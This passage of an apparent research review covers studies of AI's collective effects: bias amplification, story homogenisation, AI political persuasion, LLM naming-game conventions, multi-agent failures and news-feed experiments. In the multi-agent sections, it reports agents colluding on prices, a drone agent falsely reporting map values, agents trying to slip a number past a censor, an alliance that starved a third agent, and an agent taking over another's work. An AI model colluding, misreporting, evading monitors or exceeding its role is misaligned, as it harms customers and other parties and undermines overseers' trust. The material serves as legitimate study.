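The figures for the new participants come from answers they gave before seeing the program's judgment of that set of faces, so they weren't simply copying it. By the last block of trials with the AI, they judged 61.4 percent of the sets more sad. In the all-human chain, the small rise was no larger than chance would produce.

The program enlarged the bias because it was trained to be accurate. If the pictures gave no clue to people's answers, a program that answered "sad" at random 53 percent of the time would match those answers about 50.2 percent of the time, but one that always answered "sad" would match 53 percent. Training therefore enlarges a slight bias whenever the data are noisy. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the program on random answers, 53 percent of them "sad". The program then classified every set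 as sad. When they trained it on correct answers and introduced the same 3-point bias, the bias stayed at 3 points.

People also changed their answers more often when the AI disagreed with them (33 percent of cases) than when another person did (11 percent). When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the AI was a human, the bias still grew, but only to 55.3 percent.

Interacting with an accurate algorithm can improve people's own judgment. In a task with moving dots, it reduced the average error of their estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally. People who don't notice a biased algorithm's influence don't look for it, which makes the bias harder to correct.

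A more realistic experiment used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced white men 85 percent of the time. After people looked at these pictures, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38 percent of the time, up from 32 percent before. There was no increase among people who looked at abstract patterns instead.

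The face experiment ran the feedback loop only once. It turned a bias of 3 points into one of 11, which would be a gain of nearly 4 in the formula for feedback, far above the level at which a disturbance grows without limit. But no bias in this task can exceed 50 points, and people working alone lost most of their initial bias within a single session. To learn whether the bias would keep growing or stabilize, researchers would have to train a second program on the new participants' answers, then a third, and let people go home between rounds. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

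### Better stories that resemble each other

A machine can improve each person's work and still make the group's work less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, some could ask the language model GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help.

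Readers rated stories by writers who could get five AI ideas 8 percent more novel and 9 percent more useful, meaning suitable for the audience and publishable, than stories written without AI. The weakest writers gained most, and the most creative ones gained almost nothing. But stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike. Access to one idea raised a story's average similarity to the rest by 0.87 points on a computer-scored scale from 0 to 100, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among stories written without AI.

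Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to similarity scores applies less here, because Doshi and Hauser compared randomly formed groups that wrote on the same topics. The fixed prompts raise a more serious doubt. The model received the same one-line request for everybody who asked for an idea about the sea, and nobody could reply to it or steer it. People who wrote their own prompts might get more varied ideas.

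Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, where each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. If AI makes a story more likely to sell, each writer has a reason to use it, and readers get a narrower choice of stories. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the writers' incentive than for the narrower choice. The writers never read each other's work, and there was no market in which editors could tire of similar plots and pay more for an unusual one.

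Two later reviews accept the finding without repeating the experiment, but they differ in emphasis. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* describes AI as both an equaliser and a homogeniser of creative work. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* stresses that the effect depends on how people use the tools, and cites a meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration whose results varied widely.

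### Persuasion and accuracy

Homogeneous stories are a mild harm. Machines that change people's political opinions would threaten democratic control more directly, and the largest experiments study this kind of persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

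Tailoring the AI's arguments to each person never increased persuasion by more than one point, though many people had feared that AI would persuade this way. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best, and conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive.

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Across the whole study, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate, compared with about 70 percent in the most persuasive set-ups. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78 percent under other instructions to 62 percent when it was told to argue from information.

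The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of producing so many claims so quickly. If so, a law requiring chatbots to be accurate would make political debate more truthful without making the chatbots much less persuasive.

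*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. The AI's lead disappeared only when it had to write messages of about 50 words at human speed. AI was also better at raising money for Save the Children from people who could give away part of a £1 bonus, increasing the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

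When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### From one conversation to a whole country

A figure like 12.9 points can't be applied directly to an electorate, because the people in these studies had agreed to take part, and in the 2026 study the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. If one adult in 20 had such a conversation, the national average would move by about 0.65 points at first, and about 0.1 points of that shift would remain some months later. If a rival campaign spoke to as many people with an equally good AI, the two effects might cancel out. A campaign could also talk to the same people repeatedly,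 but these studies don't show whether the effects would add up.

Even this sum assumes that people who never spoke to the AI are unaffected. Let Y(a, p) be the average opinion of people who have talked to it (a = 1) or haven't (a = 0), when a share p of everybody else has. An experiment on scattered individuals measures Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0). The effect of the whole country using the AI is

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)] + [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)]

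The last bracket is the effect that other people's conversations have on somebody who has already had one. Testing more individuals doesn't help measure it, because they all live in a country where almost nobody else has had the conversation. Among the job applicants, this bracket was negative and cancelled the entire benefit. In politics it could be positive, if people who had changed their minds persuaded their friends, or if a few converts were enough to bring in others who were waiting for someone else to join first, as in Granovetter's crowd.

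It could also be negative, if people learned to distrust chatbots or the other side organised. Distrust has given people little protection so far. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

Experiments on private life have the same gap. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, in which flattering chatbots made people less willing to make up after a quarrel and more inclined to trust the chatbot. But the outcome of a quarrel also depends on what the other person does, and they may have consulted a chatbot too.

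Group experiments like Music Lab can capture such reactions, but only those that can happen during the game. A colour puzzle lasts five minutes, and the players have no relationship before or after it. Shirado and Christakis acknowledge that their networks had no policing, sanctions or norms. None of these experiments had a court, a trade union or a newspaper that could notice a problem and respond. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička disagree mainly about how well such responses would work. To test this, researchers would have to randomise whole towns and wait months or years for schools, parties and local papers to react, and each town would still count as only one observation.

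## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers can restart a group of language models from the same point many times, which they can't do with a town. They use these experiments to study the agents themselves and how they change each other's behaviour, not as stand-ins for people like the residents of a simulated society.

### How a group settles on a letter

A convention is an arbitrary practice that works because everyone follows it, such as shaking hands. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions without anyone telling them to. (*Science Advances* published the paper in 2025.) They used the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share a word. It repeats these steps:

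1. The computer picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Both agents see the same ten letters, in shuffled order, and each chooses one without knowing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's prompt records its last five games, including both players' letters and its score.

The prompt doesn't mention a group, so an agent can only try to match its next partner.

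Two random choices from ten letters match one time in ten, so most early games failed. Several letters stayed about equally popular for a while, then one became more popular than the rest and soon every agent used it. With three of the four models, groups reached this point by about the 15th round, but groups running Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed, and so did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

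Agreement alone shows little about the agents' intelligence, because simple programs that only store and discard words also reach agreement in the theoretical version of the game, along a similar curve.

### A bias that first choices don't reveal

Each model's groups settled on some letters more often than others, even though no letter is better than another. When the whole alphabet was available, A became the convention because single agents already preferred it. But groups also came to favour certain letters where single agents had shown no preference.

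Ashery and colleagues studied this by having agents choose between two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory of earlier games chose M between 48.7 and 50.8 percent of the time, depending on the model, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The researchers found the source by looking at how a Llama 3.1 agent reacted to its first few games. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. If agents did only this, the group would never agree, because a mismatched pair would swap letters and leave the number of agents using each letter unchanged.

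The bias appeared at the third choice. An agent that had played M and failed, then played Q and failed, chose M next 85 percent of the time. An agent with the opposite history chose Q only 45 percent of the time, when it would have done so 85 percent of the time if the model treated the letters alike. Across the most likely histories, M's share rose to 56 percent. Agents then met M more often in successful games and repeated it, which widened M's lead.

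The evidence is weaker for Claude than for the Llama models. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 about 8 percent of the time. But when Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 27 percent of the time. Ashery and colleagues count both results as collective bias.

A tester could also find this bias without running a group, by giving one agent invented histories and observing its third choice, much as the researchers did. But the tester would have to know which histories matter. Llama 3.1 agents chose Q slightly more often than M at their second choice, so a tester who stopped there would have identified the wrong letter.

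### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement and made some members always use the other letter. They counted how many of these committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

| Model | Committed agents needed to replace M with Q | Committed agents needed to replace Q with M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
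| Llama 3 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |

In similar experiments with people, the tipping point was about 25 percent. Claude's was close to that in both directions. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents, so their apparent agreement on Q was never stable.

The 2 percent figure is the most alarming because it means that one stubborn agent converted 47 others, but it comes from only three runs, in which the agents remembered three games instead of five. The agents could also give up a letter easily, since they had no reason to care which one won or to distrust a partner who kept using the wrong one. An agent that approves loans would usually have rules to follow. Still, someone trying to manipulate a group of agents could look first for its weakly held conventions,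 and a developer could do the same to protect them.

### Small teams that fail

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 situations closer to office work. An earlier title called the risks "social intelligence" risks because the failures resembled familiar human ones. The table gives six of the situations.

| Situation | Possible failure | How often it happened |
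|---|---|---|
| Three sellers set prices for identical goods | Prices climb or stay high | 1 of 5 runs with basic instructions; 0 of 5 with advice to value long-term returns; 3 of 5 with a patient persona as well |
| Seven agents that trust popular sources and three careful checkers judge a false news story | The final verdict is "true" | 6 of 10 runs |
| A biased senior doctor proposes the wrong treatment | The team adopts it | 10 of 10 runs when later agents read that the doctor was highly experienced; 0 of 10 otherwise |
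| One drone tells another what is on a map | It gives false values | 72 of 128 reports, spread over all 8 runs |
| Agents with three cultural backgrounds plan a festival | They never reach the score that counts as agreement | 2 of 3 runs without a mediator; 0 of 3 with one |
| Two agents try to pass a secret number through a censor | The number gets through | 0 of 10 runs |

Some of these risks may not need a group, although Huang and colleagues describe them all as products of interaction. GPT-4o responded to a request to plan a trip to "Springfield" with a question about which Springfield the user meant. When the same model worked as the planner in a travel-booking team, it picked one without checking. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the team's structure. But the planner went first and had not yet received anything from the other agents, so its job description is the more likely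 cause. A developer could find this out by testing the planner alone. The doctor's influence likewise depended on one sentence in the later agents' prompts.

A queue for a computer processor is a better example of a collective effect. Three agents, A, B and C, each had a job with a six-hour stage and a four-hour stage, but there were only 20 cheap hours. An agent that finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six runs, A finished its first stage and moved C ahead of B, noting in one log that it was "creating an ally". When C did the same for A, the two of them used up all the cheap hours and B never finished.

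Huang and colleagues count this as a failure, and it was unfair to B. But if the agents had kept to the queue, their three first stages would have taken 18 hours. That would have left too little cheap time for anyone's second stage, and none of them could have afforded the expensive hours. The alliance therefore completed two jobs instead of none. When promoting another agent carried an $80 fee, the alliance broke up and only A finished. Whether the fee was an improvement depends on whether the designer cares more about equal access or finished work.

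Instructing the agents helped less than changing the rules. Five agents sharing a server asked for less computing power when their prompts put the common limit first, but they still exceeded it. Mediation looked more effective, since agents planning a festival agreed in every run once an agent began to suggest compromises. However, the mediator also awarded the scores that measured agreement, so the measure was not fully independent.

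### Colluding on price

Price collusion is the group failure that researchers have studied the longest. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that Calvano and colleagues studied it in 2020 with Q-learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns which ones bring rewards. Programs that set prices independently, without communicating, could settle on prices above the competitive level. Whether those prices lasted depended on the timing of moves and on what each program could observe.

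This is called tacit collusion because the sellers have made no agreement. It can work if each seller expects the others to retaliate against undercutting. In the market that Huang and colleagues built, each unit cost 10 to supply, and the seller with the lowest price won the round's sale. At a shared price of 15, each of the three sellers earned about 1.67 per round on average. A seller that dropped its price to 14 would have earned 4, but if that had started a price war, the seller would soon have lost more than it gained.

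Huang and colleagues define collusion as requiring this kind of deterrent, but they measured only prices. Their sellers could exchange messages, so the collusion wasn't always tacit. In one run, the sellers agreed on a price of 15 at the start and discussed avoiding price wars. In another, prices rose gradually from 12 as one seller raised its price and the others followed.

All three agents still charged 15 in the tenth and last round of that second run, when the others could no longer punish an undercutter. If the agents knew the game was ending, they were probably copying each other rather than enforcing a cartel. One independent seller might be enough to break up a group of copiers, but a real cartel would retaliate against that seller.

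The patient persona may not have caused the extra collusion. With so few runs, a gap as wide as three runs to none would occur by chance about one time in six even if the persona had no effect.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had already studied collusion by language models in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) cites their paper as evidence that interacting agents can behave in deviant or unlawful ways that nobody intended. In another 2024 experiment, which *Institutional AI* set out to replicate, companies run by language models divided up a market, each specialising in some of the goods. The companies had lasting memories but did not communicate directly.

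Work from 2026 has looked at other kinds of markets. *Institutional AI* describes research by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that complemented each other. Both exploited the biases of AI shopping agents, which harmed customers even though the companies had made no agreement. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) examines markets where the sellers run different language models. This matters because agents may copy each other more easily when they run the same model.

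### Three failures and seven risk factors

Lewis Hammond and colleagues put such problems in order in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They distinguish three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- **Miscoordination:** the agents want the same thing but don't manage to fit their actions together.
- **Conflict:** the agents want different things and leave each other worse off.
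- **Collusion:** the agents cooperate when they should be competing or keeping each other in check.

The report also lists seven risk factors. Information asymmetries arise when some agents know things that others don't. Network effects depend on who is connected to whom, and selection pressures favour some kinds of agent over others. Destabilising dynamics include runaway feedback loops. Commitment and trust problems can arise when, for example, agents can't make believable promises. Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities its members lack. Multi-agent security covers the new opportunities groups of agents give attackers.

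Most of the experiments fit this scheme. The sellers colluded, and the agents that overloaded their shared server were in conflict. The members of the news panel all aimed for a correct answer but failed to combine what they knew, which is miscoordination. The drone exploited an information asymmetry, and committed agents that overturn a convention are a security problem.

The naming game fits these categories less well, because the agents coordinated perfectly. If they had settled on a harmful convention, such as rejecting a certain kind of applicant, it would have harmed people outside the game. Collusion is the nearest category, but the agents weren't seeking an advantage over anyone. A group can therefore do damage while succeeding at its own task, and a test that only checks task success would miss that damage.

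### Proposals for a sociology of machines

Psychologists have long debated whether people's behaviour depends more on their character or on the situation. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* applies this debate to AI agents. A language model's "character" is what it learned in training, and its situation is the prompt and the conversation so far. The paper argues that neither alone explains a group's behaviour, and calls for experiments that separate the two. Such experiments are easier with machines than with people, since researchers can replay a conversation with one message changed.

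The paper also points out that talking to other agents doesn't normally change the model. The convention about the letter M existed only in the records of past games in each agent's prompt, so deleting those records would have removed it, which is easier than getting rid of a bad custom in a human society. Deleting records is less effective when agents keep permanent notes, or when their conversations end up in the training data of later models, as users' conversations with Sydney did.

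The paper considers the objection that models trained on similar data will all behave alike, leaving little social behaviour to study. It argues that identical agents can still settle on different conventions, depending on how they meet and what happens first. The naming game only partly supports this. Groups running the same model and choosing from ten letters reached different conventions in different runs, but Llama 3 groups choosing between Q and M settled on M every time.

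Campedelli, a co-author of that paper, wants criminologists to study AI agents both as participants in society and as tools for committing crimes. The proposal draws on actor-network theory, which gives people and things equal standing in an analysis. It distinguishes three levels of misconduct. Deviant behaviour breaks expectations, unlawful behaviour breaks a rule or regulation, and criminal behaviour breaks the criminal law.

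The distinction is useful for price collusion. Competition law mostly punishes agreements, not high prices. Sellers that openly fix a price would look like a cartel, while Q-learning programs that reach the same price without communicating may be merely deviant, although customers pay as much in both cases. Campedelli also asks whether theories of human crime will work for machines. Deterrence is a good theory to test first, because the $80 fee changed what the agents did, but it's unclear what it would mean to punish a program.

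Both papers are plans for research, and their value will depend on whether they lead to predictions that researchers can test.

### Imitation and interaction

The agents that Huang and colleagues tested may have repeated material from their training data. This problem, called theory leakage, is especially likely here because a cartel or a team that defers to a senior doctor closely resembles a textbook case. The sellers' talk of avoiding price wars is what one would expect from a model trained on business writing.

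Imitation explains much less about the naming game, because it's hard to imagine a text that would teach a model to prefer M to Q only after two failures. Favourites also emerged when Ashery and colleagues replaced the letters with random six-character strings or rewrote the prompt in two other styles. A similar bias appeared in a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The agents' habits must still come from training, but the convention arose from their interactions.

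Price collusion does not require imitation either, since the Q-learning programs were not trained on any text. Where the behaviour comes from matters to a risk assessor. If agents only repeat human failures, the history of human institutions is a good guide to what will go wrong and what might help. That history will leave out some failures if interaction between agents also produces failures of its own.

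Changing the model alters many of the results. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it had nothing to pack. GPT-4o-mini kept to its role and waited in all ten runs, whereas the more capable Gemini 2.5 Flash took over another agent's work in nine of ten, which Huang and colleagues treat as a risk. The tipping points in the naming game varied even more between models, so a threshold measured on one model shouldn't be applied to another. Each group in that game also used a single model, while agents that meet on the open internet, for instance on the AI social network Moltbook, can run on different ones.

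The language models these two teams name are all old by the standards of December 2026. Llama 2 came out in 2023, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Huang and colleagues don't name a model for every test. Current systems such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are far more capable, and the group of agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem was about fifty times as large as the largest group in the naming game.

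Greater ability could make agents better at spotting a false majority or better at running a cartel, and these experiments can't show which. The reassuring results are the most likely to be out of date. The agents that failed to get a number past the censor all ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was a small, cheap model even when it was new, and the only feedback they got was whether the message had been blocked or misunderstood.

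## Field studies of news feeds and pricing algorithms

Groups of AI agents are still new, but companies have used algorithms to rank posts and set prices for years. Researchers can change one of these systems while people are using it, or compare places that have it with places that don't. The results come from real elections and markets, but they are harder to interpret than results from laboratory games.

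### Three tests of the news feed

A feed algorithm selects and orders the posts a user sees, largely by predicting what that user will click, share or keep watching. Critics suspect that it increases affective polarisation, or dislike of people who support the other party. Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100 degrees.

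The largest tests took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first. One companion experiment on Facebook removed reshared posts, and another, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

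Two later teams studied X, formerly Twitter, without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid some users to switch X's own algorithm on and others to switch it off (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

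| | Meta experiments | Piccardi and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform and date | Facebook and Instagram, autumn 2020 | X, summer 2024 | X, summer 2023 |
| Participants | About 23,000 in each Facebook experiment | 1,256 | 4,965 |
| Length of the change | Three months, with attitudes measured after about six weeks on average | One week, after three days of observation | Seven weeks |
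| Effect on affective polarisation | Less than 0.03 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 degrees colder with more | None detected |
| Other effects | No detectable change in most political attitudes | Less anger and sadness while scrolling with fewer hostile posts, more with more | More conservative opinions after switching the algorithm on, no change after switching it off |

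A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores are spread. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations would move someone from the exact middle of the population to about the 51st percentile.

Meta's users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on the chronological feed, and they spent much less time on the platforms. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, the team had predicted that polarisation would fall, but it hardly changed. Guess and colleagues wrote that their findings "rule out even modest effects", as quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023).

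Piccardi and colleagues targeted a much narrower set of posts. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed. A browser extension moved them so far down the feed that people in one group saw 91 percent fewer of them than the comparison group. Most participants noticed no difference.

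The estimate of 2.1 degrees is imprecise, since the data are compatible with values from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues also accepted only people whose feeds contained a fair amount of politics. They compare the change to about three years of rising hostility in the United States. The comparison helps to show the size of the change, but a week of calmer reading may not undo three years of rising hostility, because the shift may disappear once the old feed returns.

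### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is about how small an effect an experiment can detect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some algorithms ranked constructive posts higher, and others added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Each Meta experiment had a margin of error of about 0.03, so it could easily have missed an effect of that size.

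The treatments also differed. Sorting posts by date removes the algorithm's ranking but leaves in any hostile posts from accounts the user follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed hostility wherever it came from. Gauthier and colleagues compared X's two standard feeds, in which conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic version and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. Unsurprisingly, the smaller change did not alter people's feelings about the other party.

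Finally, the outcomes differed. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarisation or on which party people supported, in line with the Meta results. Opinions did change on matters then in the news, such as the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People may hold such opinions less firmly than their party loyalty. On a combined index, those who switched the algorithm on became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile.

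The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. They agree that switching to a chronological feed for a few weeks or months does little to reduce dislike of the other party, but they don't show that feeds have no political influence.

### Switching the algorithm off

Before Gauthier and colleagues' study began, about a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed and the rest used the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned members of both groups to one of the two feeds, which produced four groups.

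| Share of each group (percent) | Stayed on chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed differ from the other three groups, which had all used the algorithm, recently or for the whole study, and look much alike. Switching the algorithm off does not appear to have undone its influence, because the group that did so (last column) did not move toward the group that stayed on the chronological feed (first column).

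Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so the activists' posts kept appearing after the algorithm was gone. The researchers found 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in the feeds of those who never switched.

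Hysteresis is another name for such path dependence. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) give the example of the language app Duolingo. If long-time users stopped for a week, they would still speak the language about as well as before, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. The Meta experiments removed the algorithm for people who had used it for years, so they are open to the same objection.

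A competing explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed might react more strongly to an algorithm than other people do. They have deliberately changed the default, and they tend to be older and better educated. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but they concede that they can't rule out unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control. A cleaner test would be to switch the algorithm on for randomly chosen newcomers and later switch it off for half of them.

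Gauthier and colleagues also point to experiments in which people left Facebook. One, from 2018, reported less political polarisation, which would fit their explanation, because quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm. But Cunningham (2023), an economist who reviewed the Meta results, found that the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant without a question about how often people saw news that helped them understand each party's point of view. The experiment found no significant change in how warmly people felt toward the parties.

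Hysteresis matters more than the size of these shifts for scenarios in which humans lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues' theory must explain why people could not reverse a change they regretted. A list of followed accounts is a very weak form of lock-in, since anyone can clear it in an afternoon. But few people seem to have done so, perhaps because they had come to like what they were reading.

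### A comparison that moved

Meta changed its algorithm during Guess and colleagues' study, introducing 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected that the experiment had therefore compared the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that carried less misinformation than usual. Using other data from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent after the election.

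This weakens the study's finding that the ordinary algorithm protects people from untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues reported 40.9 percent less of it in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 percent fall and were in force throughout the experiment, then without them the algorithmic feed would still have had about 22 percent less, roughly half the reported difference. This correction is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the measures may have affected the chronological feed too.

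The criticism weakens the results on attitudes less. The average participant answered the questions about polarisation in early November, just as the decline began, so the cleaner feed had little time to change anyone's mind. Guess and colleagues had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. But that caveat was about the alternative they gave to users, whereas Bagchi and colleagues object that the ordinary feed also changed.

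The researchers registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms, and the public still doesn't know when most of Meta's 63 safeguards took effect. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company that knew it was being studied could temporarily improve its algorithm. They don't accuse Meta of doing that, and the election gave it an obvious reason to add the safeguards. Some employees have said that Meta later dropped them because it wanted to grow.

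Platforms keep changing. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger reports having lost faith in one-off online field experiments because the knowledge they produce goes out of date so quickly. X's algorithm in the summer of 2023 was the product of one owner at one moment, and its conservative tilt may not last. The finding that people keep following accounts an algorithm has shown them should last longer, since it depends more on users' habits than on one feed's settings.

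### What trials of individuals leave out

All these experiments changed the feeds of thousands of people and left everyone else's alone. Like the persuasion experiments, they therefore do not measure how everyone else's exposure affects one person.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a power grid. Suppose researchers want to know whether surges in demand cause blackouts, and they create surges at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates, the lights stay on everywhere, and the researchers conclude that surges are harmless. If they create surges at enough substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The substations with and without surges again look the same, so the researchers could still conclude that surges are harmless, even though the surges caused the blackout.

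If a feed rewards outrage, a party may choose angrier candidates and newspapers may give more space to quarrels. Somebody who receives a calmer feed for an experiment still has to live with those candidates and newspapers. Even if these changes had made everybody in the country 5 degrees colder toward the other party, the experiment would show no difference between its two groups, because both would have cooled equally.

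*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm left readers with a worse view of the other side than posts from a chronological feed. The paper also notes that the Meta experiment could not detect whether algorithms change what people write. Stray and colleagues expect their algorithms to reduce polarisation further if a whole platform adopted them, partly because writers would have a reason to produce friendlier posts. This is plausible but untested, and writers might equally learn to make hostile posts look friendly to the classifier.

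Researchers can get closer to a society-wide effect by comparing whole regions, which captures how neighbours and local politicians react. Some studies compare areas that got the internet or social media at different times, for reasons that had little to do with politics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that such studies fairly consistently link social media to more hate crime, less trust, and more polarisation or support for populists. But nobody assigned the regions at random, so those that got fast internet early may differ in other ways. These comparisons still miss anything that affects the whole country at once.

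But any null result could be explained away too easily by appealing to effects that no experiment can detect. Cunningham tried to estimate how much larger social media's total effect might be than the effect measured in experiments. In the United States, affective polarisation rose by about 1.1 standard deviations in 40 years. After allowing for the short duration of the Meta experiments, the friends whose feeds didn't change and other differences, Cunningham guessed that the total effect might be 10 or 20 times what such experiments measure. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about the smallest they could detect, would then become 0.3 to 0.6, or between a quarter and a little over half of the rise.

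Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media caused most of the growth in American polarisation. Polarisation had been growing for two decades before the platforms existed, cable television and talk radio spread plenty of partisan anger, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent increase. Between 1996 and 2012, American polarisation also grew most in the groups least likely to be online. This last finding counts against the idea that personal feeds directly polarise their users, but it is weaker evidence against indirect effects, which could reach people who don't use social media through parties and television.

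The comparison with other countries is the hardest to reconcile with the view that algorithms are mainly responsible. It also supports Jedlička's view that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which AI erodes trust until a society can't respond to a shock, requires the society-wide effect to be large in many countries at once. Feed experiments don't rule that out, but the trends across countries so far give it little support.

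### Who pays when both petrol stations use the software

Petrol prices are easier to study at the group level, because a small local market can contain just one or two stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined whether pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations, where it became widely available in 2017. A station's margin is the difference between what it charges for fuel and what it pays.

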